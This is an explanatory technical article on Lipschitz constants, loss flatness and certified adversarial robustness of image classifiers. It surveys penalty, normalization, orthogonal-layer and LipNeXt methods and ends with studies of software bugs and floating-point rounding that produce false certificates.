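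A low κ isn't necessary even for loss robustness. If we give the classifier with s = 0.25 a second feature that equals 100 for every input and has a weight of zero, the score, the loss and L stay the same. But κ includes the squared length of the features, so it rises from 0.015 to about 154. The example is artificial, although a bias term in an earlier layer can produce such a constant feature.

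A low Lipschitz constant L for the whole network is enough to make the loss robust, even without flatness. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits has a length of at most √2, so changing the input by a distance d can raise the loss by at most √2·L·d. With L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.5 for the rise in loss, this guarantees robustness within a radius of 0.35, however sharp the loss is. Flatness can enlarge this radius. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, the corrected joint bound gives about 2.2 for the same L and tolerance.

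This shortcut doesn't work if only the feature extractor has a low constant, as in the theorem of Walter and colleagues, because large last-layer weights can still make the logits change quickly. Their two-part guarantee therefore needs some measure of the last layer. They use κ, but the norm of w would also work.

### The case against a low global constant

In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) proved that a network can classify every example correctly under every permitted attack and still have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. They assume that examples of different classes are always more than twice the attack size apart, so no altered image could have come from two classes. The theorem covers nearly every common activation function, including ReLU. Their classifier outputs a single number and predicts the class label closest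 to it, but they note that the result extends easily to networks with one logit per class.

A simple way to build such a network is to add the term 1,000 · max(0, x₁ − 2) to one logit of an already robust network. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the new term is zero for every image and the network's predictions stay the same. But its logits now change at a rate of about 1,000 or more in the region x₁ > 2, which no image can reach.

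The steep region can also lie among possible inputs. Suppose every example has x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1, and an attacker can move it by up to 0.5. A score that climbs steadily from −5 to 5 between x = −0.005 and x = 0.005, and is constant everywhere else, has a global Lipschitz constant of 1,000. Attacked examples stay at least 0.5 from zero, where the score is constant, so the attacker can't change any prediction.

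In both cases the local Lipschitz constant near the data is small, and only that region matters for the attacks in question. Liang and Huang use this to criticise the common argument that large layer norms give a network a large global constant, which gives it large local constants near the data, which make it fragile. Their theorem shows that a large global constant does not imply large local constants near the data. They also show that the argument's first step can fail, because a network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a global constant of zero. For example, ReLU(−b · ReLU(ax)) is zero for every x when b is positive, however large a and b are.

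The theorem shows only that such networks exist. To test this in practice, Liang and Huang trained four kinds of CIFAR-10 network while shrinking the layer norms in several ways. Weight decay penalises large weights, and singular value clipping caps how far a layer can stretch its input. Their own method, norm decay, adds the norms of the layers to the training loss. The networks had almost zero accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ limits of 4/255 and 8/255, so Liang and Huang compared them at 1/255. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, for ordinary training and for the strongest setting of each method.

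| Network | Ordinary | Weight decay | Singular value clipping | Norm decay (ℓ1) | Norm decay (ℓ∞) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 |

The strongest setting reduced robustness in all 16 cases, while milder settings had mixed effects. For instance, clipping at a cap of 1.5 instead of 0.5 raised the ResNet-18's robustness to 43.2%. Liang and Huang suggest that a network with restricted weights may have to give up some local smoothness to stay accurate. They also found that the layers of adversarially trained networks had norms similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks.

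These experiments are stronger evidence against shrinking layer norms than against a low global constant. Liang and Huang did not measure the networks' Lipschitz constants, and layer norms can be a poor guide to them. Standard versions of ResNet, SENet and RegNet also contain normalization steps that can cancel the effect of smaller weights. The comparison doesn't include margins either, and a smaller constant helps only if the margins don't shrink with it. Fazlyab and colleagues instead bounded the constant of the whole network and found that robust training lowered the bound for small MNIST networks.

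Liang and Huang also attacked a published network whose convolutional layers cannot increase the ℓ2 size of any change to their input. Its accuracy under attack was 8.4% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. But ℓ∞ changes of that size can far exceed the usual ℓ2 limit. The result shows that an ℓ2 constraint is a poor defence against large ℓ∞ attacks, but not how well it works against the ℓ2 attacks it was designed for.

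### The case for a global bound

Robustness requires limiting the network's sensitivity only near the data, but a defender doesn't know in advance which inputs will arrive. A local constant holds around one input, so certifying 10,000 test images takes 10,000 local calculations. A global bound takes one calculation after training, and each certificate then takes a single pass through the network and a division. The global bound also holds at inputs that look nothing like the training data, where a network that is smooth around its training images might be steep.

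Liang and Huang accept that a small global constant ensures small local ones, but object that it may make the network less expressive. Their example is the function 1/x between 0.5 and 1, whose slope reaches 4 in magnitude, so no function with a constant of 1 can fit it well. This matters when a network has to output exact values, but a classifier could divide both the function and any threshold by 4 without changing its decisions. The example therefore doesn't show that a low constant harms classification.

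In 2024, Walter and colleagues wrote that global Lipschitz constants are usually too vague and local ones are impractical to compute. They noted that a small global constant helps to control the local ones but reduces clean accuracy.

Local Lipschitz constants offer some middle ground. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* derives local certificates from the ReLUs that are switched off at a given input. If a ReLU's input is far enough below zero, no small change to the network's input can switch it on, so the certificate can leave out that neuron within a known distance. Removing such neurons leaves smaller weight matrices, and the product of their norms is a local Lipschitz constant. In a small MNIST network, at most half of the neurons in each layer were active at any test image, and the local constants were typically two to three times smaller than the global one.

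For example, in the two-pixel network, the second feature is zero at (0.6, 0.4) and stays zero for any change smaller than 0.141. Without that feature, the logits change at a rate of at most 7.07 instead of 21.2, so the certified radius triples from 0.033 to 0.1.

How much a local Lipschitz constant improves on the global one depends on the network. Liang and Huang's theorem allows the gap between them to be arbitrarily large, but Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated a factor of only 1.13 for their small trained network. When the gap is that small, a tight global bound is nearly as good as a local one.

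### Flatness in robust networks

The evidence that robust networks tend to be flat is mostly correlational. Stutz and colleagues, who found the strong correlation on attacked images, also found that flatness on the training images predicted robustness on test images. But replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function such as SiLU or GeLU seemed to make networks flatter without making them clearly more robust, which is evidence that flatness is not sufficient. Testing whether it is necessary would require looking for networks that are robust and sharp.

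The adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Walter and colleagues is weak evidence against the claim that flatness is necessary. It was far more robust than the ordinary network but slightly sharper, though the difference in sharpness is small and neither network is very sharp. The comparison does show that a large gain in robustness doesn't require a flatter loss in the last layer's weights.

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) reaches a related conclusion about flatness in the input. It takes the steepest slope of the loss within the attacker's reach of each image and averages this slope over the data distribution. The loss under attack on new images is at most the loss on attacked training images plus a term that grows with this average slope. Adversarial training produced small slopes around the training images, but the average over the data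 distribution grew much faster during training than the average over the training images.

This result is also an upper bound, so small slopes are sufficient but not necessary for a small gap between training and test robustness. It supports the view that flatness has only a local effect, because smoothness around the training images did not carry over to new ones. It suggests fixing this with smoothness in the pixels across the whole data source, which is closer to a Lipschitz condition than to a low κ.

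### A low constant limits confidence

The two properties can conflict. Let L be the whole network's Lipschitz constant under ℓ2, and consider an image at distance d from the decision boundary. The top two logits are equal at the boundary, and the gap between them can change by at most √2·L per unit of distance, so the gap at the image is at most √2·L·d. With two classes, this gap is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

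With L = 1 and d = 0.5, the log-odds are at most 0.71, which caps the probability of the predicted class at 0.67. Any additional classes reduce the probability left for the top two, so the cap still applies. The table gives the smallest L that allows each confidence level at a distance of 0.5, and the uncertainty term in κ for two classes.

| Probability of the predicted class | Log-odds | Smallest possible L | Uncertainty term |
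| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 6.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 9.8 | 0.002 |

A network that becomes flat by becoming confident therefore needs a larger L. The conflict is milder for images further from the boundary. At a distance of 2, a network with L = 1 can reach a probability of 0.94.

The theorem of Walter and colleagues uses the extractor's Lipschitz constant, which can stay at 1 while w grows. The last layer's spectral norm would then have to be at least 6.5 to give a probability of 0.99 at a distance of 0.5. But the corrected bound depends on the product of the extractor's constant and the norm of w, so moving the steepness into the last layer doesn't avoid the problem.

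The two properties also stop conflicting at low confidence. In the one-weight classifier, reducing s from 10 to 2.4 lowers L but raises κ almost a hundredfold. Reducing s further lowers both. At s = 0.25 both are small, but the classifier gives the correct class a probability of only 0.56, and its loss is 0.58. A network can thus have a low Lipschitz constant and a flat loss because its predictions have low confidence. Ordinary training discourages this because it minimizes the loss.

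Rescaling the logits leaves every decision unchanged, so none of this limits how robust the predictions can be. The conflict matters to anyone who wants a low L, a flat loss and a low training loss at the same time.

### How the claim changed between 2024 and 2026

In 2024, Walter and colleagues argued for combining the two properties partly on grounds of accuracy. They noted that reducing the global constant indefinitely harms performance on clean images. Flatness had a theoretical link to good performance on new data, so they concluded that a network with both properties would be accurate as well as robust. This is a reason to want both properties, but it does not prove that robustness requires them. The theorem linking flatness to performance on new data also uses the full relative flatness measure, not the simplified κ, and assumes that the features have a smooth distribution.

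In its review of earlier work, the same paper cites Liang and Huang for the point that a network with a large global Lipschitz constant can still be robust. This contradicts the stronger reading of the paper's abstract.

In the 2025 preprint, Walter and colleagues drop the global Lipschitz constant from the abstract and refer in the introduction to the "local Lipschitz continuity of the feature extractor". The lemma and the bound still assume one constant L for the extractor, and the inequality is the same as in 2024. The new wording is reasonable because a local constant is enough for the step from pixels to features.

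The 2026 version's central claim, that flatness implies local but not global robustness, still depends on a Lipschitz constant. Any network with a finite L is robust within some distance of every image with a positive margin, whether or not its loss is flat. The size of that distance matters, and it can't be determined in pixels from κ without a limit on how fast the features change as the pixels change. Walter and colleagues conclude that robustness over larger distances requires further assumptions about the data.

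In their 2026 abstract, Walter and colleagues also make the new claim that robustness beyond a local neighbourhood requires a loss that curves sharply away from the data. The one-weight classifier is a counterexample for prediction robustness. The curvature of its loss in x is highest at the decision boundary, where it equals s²/4. This maximum is 25 for s = 10 but only 0.016 for s = 0.25, and both classifiers keep their label over the same distance.

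A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. With two classes, the loss has to reach 0.69 at the decision boundary. If a confident network keeps its loss near zero for most of the way there, the loss has to rise to 0.69 over the remaining distance. With s = 10, the loss is still only 0.007 halfway to the boundary. A network that is correct, confident and loss robust almost as far as the boundary therefore has sharp curvature, but a less confident network can keep the same labels without it.

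## How is a Lipschitz bound enforced?

Most methods for building a network with a small Lipschitz constant L limit each layer's constant to at most 1. If no layer can enlarge a change in its input, a chain of such layers can't either, so the network is 1-Lipschitz by design. This avoids the NP-hard problem of finding L after training. The choice of 1 is a convention, because only the ratio of the margin to L affects the certified radius. ReLU already has a constant of 1, so these methods mainly have to control the spectral norms of the linear layers.

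The rule always gives a valid bound, but the true constant may be much lower. A matrix stretches or shrinks perpendicular directions by factors called singular values, the largest of which is the spectral norm. If each layer preserves a few directions and shrinks the rest, successive layers can shrink different directions, and the network's true constant then falls far below 1. This makes its margins smaller than they need to be. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values equal 1. Many methods therefore aim for orthogonal weights, a stricter condition than a spectral norm of at most 1.

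Brau and colleagues divide the methods according to whether the constraint acts through the loss, the formula for the weights or the optimizer. A constraint in the loss holds only approximately, while the other two kinds can hold exactly, apart from rounding.

### Penalties and spectral normalization

The softest method leaves the weights free and adds a penalty to the training loss. In Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, the penalty on a weight matrix W is

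(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero only if the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. With the right step size, one gradient step on the penalty changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

During training, however, the penalty competes with the classification loss, and repeating the correction until it converges after every update would take too much computation. The weights end up close to orthogonal, but this isn't guaranteed, so a certificate still requires computing the actual norms of the trained layers.

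Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm whenever the network runs during training. It finds the norm by power iteration. For example, suppose W has rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1), and the iteration starts from the vector v = (1, 0).

1. Multiply v by W. The result, (0.6, 0.8), has length 1, which is the first estimate of the norm.
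2. Multiply this result by the transpose Wᵀ, which gives (1, 0.8).
3. Divide by the length of that vector, 1.28, to get a new v of (0.78, 0.62).
4. Multiply the new v by W. The result has length 1.334, which is the second estimate.

Further rounds bring the estimate closer to the true norm, 1.34164, from below. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so its result is safe to use in a certificate. It replaces W with WᵀW, repeats this with each new matrix, and after k rounds takes the 2ᵏ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

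| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00000 | 1.41421 |
| 1 | 1.33435 | 1.34576 |
| 2 | 1.34155 | 1.34167 |

Stopping power iteration too early can underestimate the spectral norm of W. The first estimate here is 1, so dividing W by it would leave W unchanged, even though W lengthens some vectors by 34%. In training, one round of power iteration per update is usually enough, because the weights change slowly and the previous v is a good starting point.

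Dividing W by its true norm gives singular values of 1 and 0.33. The layer satisfies the constraint, but it shrinks inputs along one direction to about a third of their length, so the bound for a stack of such layers can be loose.

### Putting the bound into the prediction

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced GloRo, short for "globally robust", in 2021. It uses ordinary layers without forcing any of them to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. At each training step, power iteration estimates the layers' spectral norms, and their product gives a bound on L. GloRo then adds an "abstain" class, whose logit is the runner-up's logit plus √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius to certify.

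With logits of 2.1 and 1.4, a radius of 0.424 and L = 1, the abstain logit is 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0, so the first class still has the highest logit and the network certifies its prediction. If L = 2, the abstain logit is 2.6 and the network abstains. Training applies cross-entropy to all the classes, including the abstain class, so it can lower the loss by enlarging the margin or reducing L.

The bound is still a product of norms. GloRo tightens this bound by including it in the training loss, but does not guarantee that it equals the network's true Lipschitz constant.

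### Orthogonal layers

A stricter method builds the bound into the formula for the weights. The optimizer adjusts a matrix of free parameters θ, and a fixed formula converts θ into the layer's weights. Every value of θ gives a layer that satisfies the bound, so gradient descent can run as usual. Each training step must evaluate the formula and differentiate through it. After training, the network can usually store the resulting weights, so prediction takes no more computation than with an ordinary layer.

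The Cayley transform turns any square matrix θ into an orthogonal matrix Q:

A = θ − θᵀ and Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

1. Transposing A reverses its sign, so Aᵀ = −A. A matrix with this property is skew-symmetric.
2. For every vector v, the product v·Av equals its own negative, so it is zero. If (I + A)v were zero, v·v would therefore be zero too, and v would have to be the zero vector. This means that I + A has an inverse.
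3. The transpose of Q is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A).
4. Multiplying the two gives QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The two middle factors can change places, after which everything cancels and leaves I. Q therefore preserves every length.

For example, let θ have 0.5 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53 degrees. The optimizer can change the 0.5 to any other number, and Q will still be a rotation.

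Brau and colleagues list several other formulas that produce orthogonal weights. In the table, A is again θ − θᵀ, and C is a triangular matrix with θᵀθ = CCᵀ.

| Method | Formula | Main computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | inverse of a full matrix |
| Matrix exponential (SOC) | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | repeated multiplication |
| Polar factor (LOT) | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | inverse square root |
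| Cholesky | θ(Cᵀ)⁻¹ | triangular factorization |
| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | inverse of a smaller matrix |

A block reflector reverses every vector in the span of θ's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. If θ is the single column (1, 2), the reflector has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). θ needs fewer columns than rows, because any invertible square θ gives −I.

The Cholesky form avoids the matrix square root in LOT. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, added large residual dense layers of this kind to the end of existing networks and found them especially effective for increasing capacity.

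### Rescaled and residual layers

Rescaling is simpler than making a matrix exactly orthogonal. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, proposed a method called AOL, which needs neither an inverse nor power iteration. Let G = θᵀθ, and let dᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of G. AOL divides column i of θ by √dᵢ. A short proof shows that the resulting layer has a constant of at most 1:

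1. For any vector x, ‖θx‖² is the sum of Gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j.
2. Each of these terms is at most |Gᵢⱼ|(xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2, because the product of two numbers never exceeds half the sum of their squares.
3. G is symmetric, so adding up the terms gives ‖θx‖² ≤ Σᵢ dᵢxᵢ².
4. For an input u to the rescaled layer, dividing the columns has the same effect as setting xᵢ = uᵢ/√dᵢ. The squared length of the output is therefore at most Σᵢ uᵢ², which is the squared length of u.

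If θ has rows (1.6, 0.9) and (0, 2), then G has rows (2.56, 1.44) and (1.44, 4.81), which sum to 4 and 6.25. AOL divides the columns of θ by the square roots of these sums, 2 and 2.5, which gives the rows (0.8, 0.36) and (0, 0.8). The resulting matrix has singular values 1 and 0.64.

The tightness of the bound depends on θ. If the columns are already perpendicular, the off-diagonal entries of G are zero and AOL gives an orthogonal matrix. By a rough calculation, a 512 × 512 matrix of random Gaussian weights has a spectral norm of only 0.46 after rescaling, so it shrinks every vector by more than half. Prach and Lampert report that training brings the weights close to orthogonal, where this shrinkage is small.

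Residual layers need different treatment. An ordinary residual layer adds its input to its output, giving x + f(x). Even if f has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and the product bound for 20 such layers is about a million. Convex potential layers (CPL) subtract a suitably scaled term instead:

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀReLU(θx + b)

Suppose x changes by d. The inputs of the ReLUs then change by u = θd, and their outputs change by some v. The inequality behind LipSDP, v·(u − v) ≥ 0, limits the change in the layer's output:

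‖d − (2/‖θ‖²)θᵀv‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − (4/‖θ‖²) · v·(u − v) ≤ ‖d‖²

With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, a CPL layer computes x − 2·max(0, x) = −|x|. When a plain ReLU network represents the same function, the product of its layers' norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant.

CPL needs the spectral norm of θ, so an underestimate from power iteration would break its guarantee. SLL layers avoid this by using the row sums from AOL instead of the spectral norm. SLL layers come from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), which looks for a common basis for spectral normalization, orthogonal layers, CPL and AOL.

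### Constraints from matrix inequalities

LipSDP can constrain a network during training as well as measure it afterwards. Training then optimizes the network's weights jointly with the multipliers that LipSDP assigns to the ReLUs. The constraint contains products of the weights and multipliers, so the problem is no longer convex.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* changes the variables to make the constraint convex. Its first method, Lip-Loop, alternates between gradient steps on the loss and a semidefinite program that enforces the bound. On MNIST, this gave a bound of 9.8, compared with 140.6 for an ordinary network of similar accuracy. The computation needed to solve the semidefinite program grows with the cube of the number of activations, which rules out large networks.

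The second method, which uses randomized subspaces, splits the constraint into one condition per layer. For a layer with weight matrix W and limit τ, the matrix τI − WᵀW must have no negative eigenvalues, which means that the layer's squared spectral norm is at most τ. The method checks this condition only within a random low-dimensional subspace and penalizes violations in the loss. The table compares it with GloRo and with LipDiff, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem.

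| Dataset | Method | Bound on L | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 35.45 | 5,520 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipDiff | 14.82 | 2,777 | 60.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | Randomized subspace | 13.58 | 1,102 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet | GloRo | 195,633 | 2,157 | 5.28 |
| ImageNet | LipDiff | 52,546 | 29,648 | 116.8 |
| ImageNet | Randomized subspace | 65,464 | 1,533 | 5.41 |

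Memory use is much lower than with LipDiff. The bounds of 35.45 and 13.58 are for two separately trained networks, with clean accuracies of 77% and 83%, so the lower value isn't a tighter estimate for the same network. Without the margins, the bounds also don't show which network is more robust. On ImageNet, all the bounds are too large to be useful. With L at 65,464, certifying even a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 13,000.

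Splitting the network into layers also loses LipSDP's main advantage, because the smallest valid τ for a layer is its squared spectral norm, so the final bound is again the product of the layers' spectral norms. A theorem in the paper states that this product equals the LipSDP bound, but the |x| network is a counterexample, with a product of 2 and a LipSDP bound of 1.

Checking a layer only on a subspace can miss the direction it stretches most. For the matrix W with rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1), a check along (1, 0) alone would accept τ = 1, although the squared norm is 1.8. The paper claims that the bound holds "with high probability", based on a lemma about random projections. That lemma requires the projection to be independent of the weights, but training adjusts the weights against one fixed projection. A sound certificate therefore requires computing the full norm of each trained layer.

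### Why convolutions are harder

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. A 3 × 3 kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, but the matrix that represents the same layer acting on a whole 32 × 32 image has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. Inverting or factorizing a matrix this large at every training step is impractical.

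Normalizing a convolution kernel to length 1 does not limit the layer's Lipschitz constant to 1. For example, a kernel with the two weights 0.6 and 0.8 has length 1 as a vector. If it wraps around at the edges of a row of pixels, it multiplies a row of equal pixels by 1.4 and shrinks a row that alternates between a value and its negative to 0.2 times its size. The layer can therefore enlarge some changes to its input by 40%.

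Constant and alternating rows are two of the frequencies into which the Fourier transform splits a signal. A convolution with wrap-around edges acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the channels by a small matrix. In 2021, Trockman and Kolter applied the Cayley transform to each of these matrices. The resulting layer is exactly orthogonal, but its equivalent kernel covers the whole image. The network therefore multiplies in the frequency domain, with a Fourier transform before and an inverse transform after, even when making predictions.

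Other constructions keep a small kernel. BCOP composes several small orthogonal pieces into one kernel, and AOL extends its row sums to all overlapping positions of the kernel. SOC takes the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution, but it must recompute the exponential's series for every input. Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, used a soft penalty rather than a hard constraint, based on an upper bound on a convolution's singular values that is fast enough to compute for this purpose.

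The extra computation can take little time. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that generalizes BCOP to kernels of any size, including those that skip pixels. On ImageNet, with 256 images per batch, the library's orthogonal convolution took at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary one. The library also stores the exponential for SOC once per update, so the time spent computing it does not depend on the number of images.

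### Fading gradients and sorting activations

Training sends the gradient backwards through the same layers, so a layer that shrinks changes in its input also shrinks the gradient. If each layer shrinks a component of the gradient to 90% of its length, 12% is left after 20 layers. ReLU can shrink the gradient more because it removes the gradient wherever its input is negative. If this removes half of the squared length each time, 20 layers shrink the gradient about a thousandfold. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot compensate with larger weights as an ordinary network can.

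If the layers shrink their inputs along the directions that separate the classes, the robustness certificates weaken, because the margin grows more slowly than the Lipschitz bound allows.

GroupSort solves the problem by dividing a layer's values into small groups and sorting each group. With groups of two, the activation is called MaxMin or MinMax, and it turns (1, 3) into (3, 1). Sorting rearranges the values without deleting any, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient.

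The function |x| illustrates the difference between sorting and ReLU activations. A first layer with norm 1 maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a second layer with norm 1 subtracts the two entries and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Brau and colleagues note that plain ReLU layers under the same norm limit cannot represent this function while preserving the gradient. ReLU layers with a suitable residual connection, such as CPL, avoid this limitation.

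As an alternative to MaxMin, *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes a zigzag function with slopes of 1, −1 and 1, which also preserves the size of the gradient.

### How LipNeXt reaches a billion parameters

Computing orthogonal weights from a formula adds work to every training step, and Fourier-based convolutions add more. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this extra computation. Its network stores orthogonal matrices directly and uses an optimizer that keeps them orthogonal.

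An ordinary gradient step would break orthogonality. LipNeXt instead removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices and converts the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ. It then replaces the current matrix X with X·exp(Δ), which is orthogonal because X and exp(Δ) both are.

Calculating the exponential exactly would take a lot of computation. But large models train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so Δ is small and the first few terms of the series are nearly exact. LipNeXt uses I + Δ + Δ²/2 if the norm of Δ is below 0.05. It adds one or two more terms for norms up to 1 and computes the full exponential beyond that. Hu and colleagues report that this adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

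The dropped terms make the matrices drift slowly away from orthogonality. For a 2 × 2 matrix with Δ at the 0.05 limit, each update lengthens vectors by about 2 parts in 10 million, which adds up to 0.2% after 10,000 updates. LipNeXt therefore resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data. To stabilize training, it also returns to an earlier set of weights at regular intervals and applies only half of the change accumulated since then.

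LipNeXt has no convolutions. Each block combines neighbouring pixels as follows:

1. It adds a learned value to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. An orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels at each pixel.
3. A quarter of the channels move by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and wrap around at the edges. The other channels stay in place.
4. The transpose of R undoes the mixing, and a second orthogonal matrix M mixes the channels again.
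5. After adding a bias, the block takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Shifting pixels only rearranges values, and taking absolute values changes only signs, so every step has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The absolute value is closely related to MinMax, because rotating a pair of values by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one and rotating back gives the pair's maximum and minimum. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0%, and it fell to 62.2% without the shifts and to 79.0% when all the channels were shifted.

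Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel and wrap around at the edges. It states that such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) fails because two copies offset by one pixel overlap in one place, where their product is 0.48 instead of the required zero. This argument extends to kernels up to about half the width of the image, but the printed proof has a gap, and the theorem fails for wider kernels. On a ring of three pixels, for instance, the weights (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserve every length. LipNeXt is unaffected because it uses only shifts.

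Nearly all the parameters are in R and M. With 32 blocks and 4,096 channels, these matrices contain 32 × 2 × 4,096² entries, or about 1.07 billion. An orthogonal matrix has only about half as many degrees of freedom as entries, so the parameter count somewhat overstates the network's flexibility.

The table gives ImageNet training times on one machine with eight H100 processors. LiResNet penalizes a product of norms estimated by power iteration, and BRONet uses block reflectors with Fourier transforms.

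| Network | Parameters | Minutes per pass through the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

LipNeXt is fast partly because it trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that modern processors handle quickly. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format, so Hu and colleagues trained it with 32-bit numbers. BRONet needs complex numbers, which use about as much memory as 64-bit ones. The speed comparison therefore measures the whole training setup, not just the efficiency of the new optimizer.

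### Attention and normalization

Attention does not fit the design rule because it has no finite global Lipschitz constant. For each part of the input, called a token, an attention layer outputs a weighted average of all the tokens, and softmax computes the weights from products of tokens. Suppose there are three tokens with the values 0, R and −R, and all the layer's own weights equal 1. The output for the first token is 0, and if that token moves slightly away from 0, its output changes (2R² + 1)/3 times as fast. This factor is 1 for R = 1 and 67 for R = 10, and it grows without limit as R increases.

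*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a bounded region. Pixel values are bounded, so an image transformer can have one, but a loose bound on that constant gives tiny certified radii.

Changing the attention formula can help bound a transformer's Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a version that replaces dot products with squared distances. Its bound depends on the number of tokens but not on the magnitude of the inputs. LipsFormer, a transformer with a provable bound, uses the cosine of the angle between tokens instead. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs attention layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the permitted step size depends on the range of the inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no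 transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Normalization layers cause a similar problem. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the features and divides by their standard deviation. It turns (0.01, −0.01) into (1, −1), a hundredfold increase, and the factor grows without limit as the features become more equal. Batch normalization divides by a standard deviation measured during training. This value is fixed when the network makes predictions, but dividing by 0.1 still enlarges changes tenfold. Boissin and colleagues replace both with layers that only subtract a mean.

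They also provide residual connections that preserve the 1-Lipschitz bound. One computes αx + (1 − α)f(x) with α between 0 and 1, which is a weighted average of two 1-Lipschitz functions. Another applies f to half of the channels and leaves the other half unchanged.

### Software errors and rounding

Faulty code can make a certificate invalid even when the theorem behind it is correct. Boissin and colleagues tested published layers and found that an activation meant to preserve length lacked a factor of 1/√2. Its true Lipschitz constant was √2, so each use could make the certified radii too large by a factor of up to 1.41. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that GloRo's published code could compute a constant of 0 for networks with very small weights, which would certify any prediction at any radius.

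Rounding in the network creates a further problem, even if the certifier's own arithmetic is exact. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network's output changes in small jumps. Two arbitrarily close inputs can fall on opposite sides of a jump, and the network as executed therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated whether this can invalidate certificates from the formally verified certifier.

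Murray first searched networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for any false certificate. He found 30 per network in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, he searched around the certified test images and found none. The networks' rounding errors were tiny compared with the slack in most certificates.

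An attacker who controls the weights can exploit rounding to produce false certificates. Murray added 1 million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect on the logits and none on L. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases small differences between neurons. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images.

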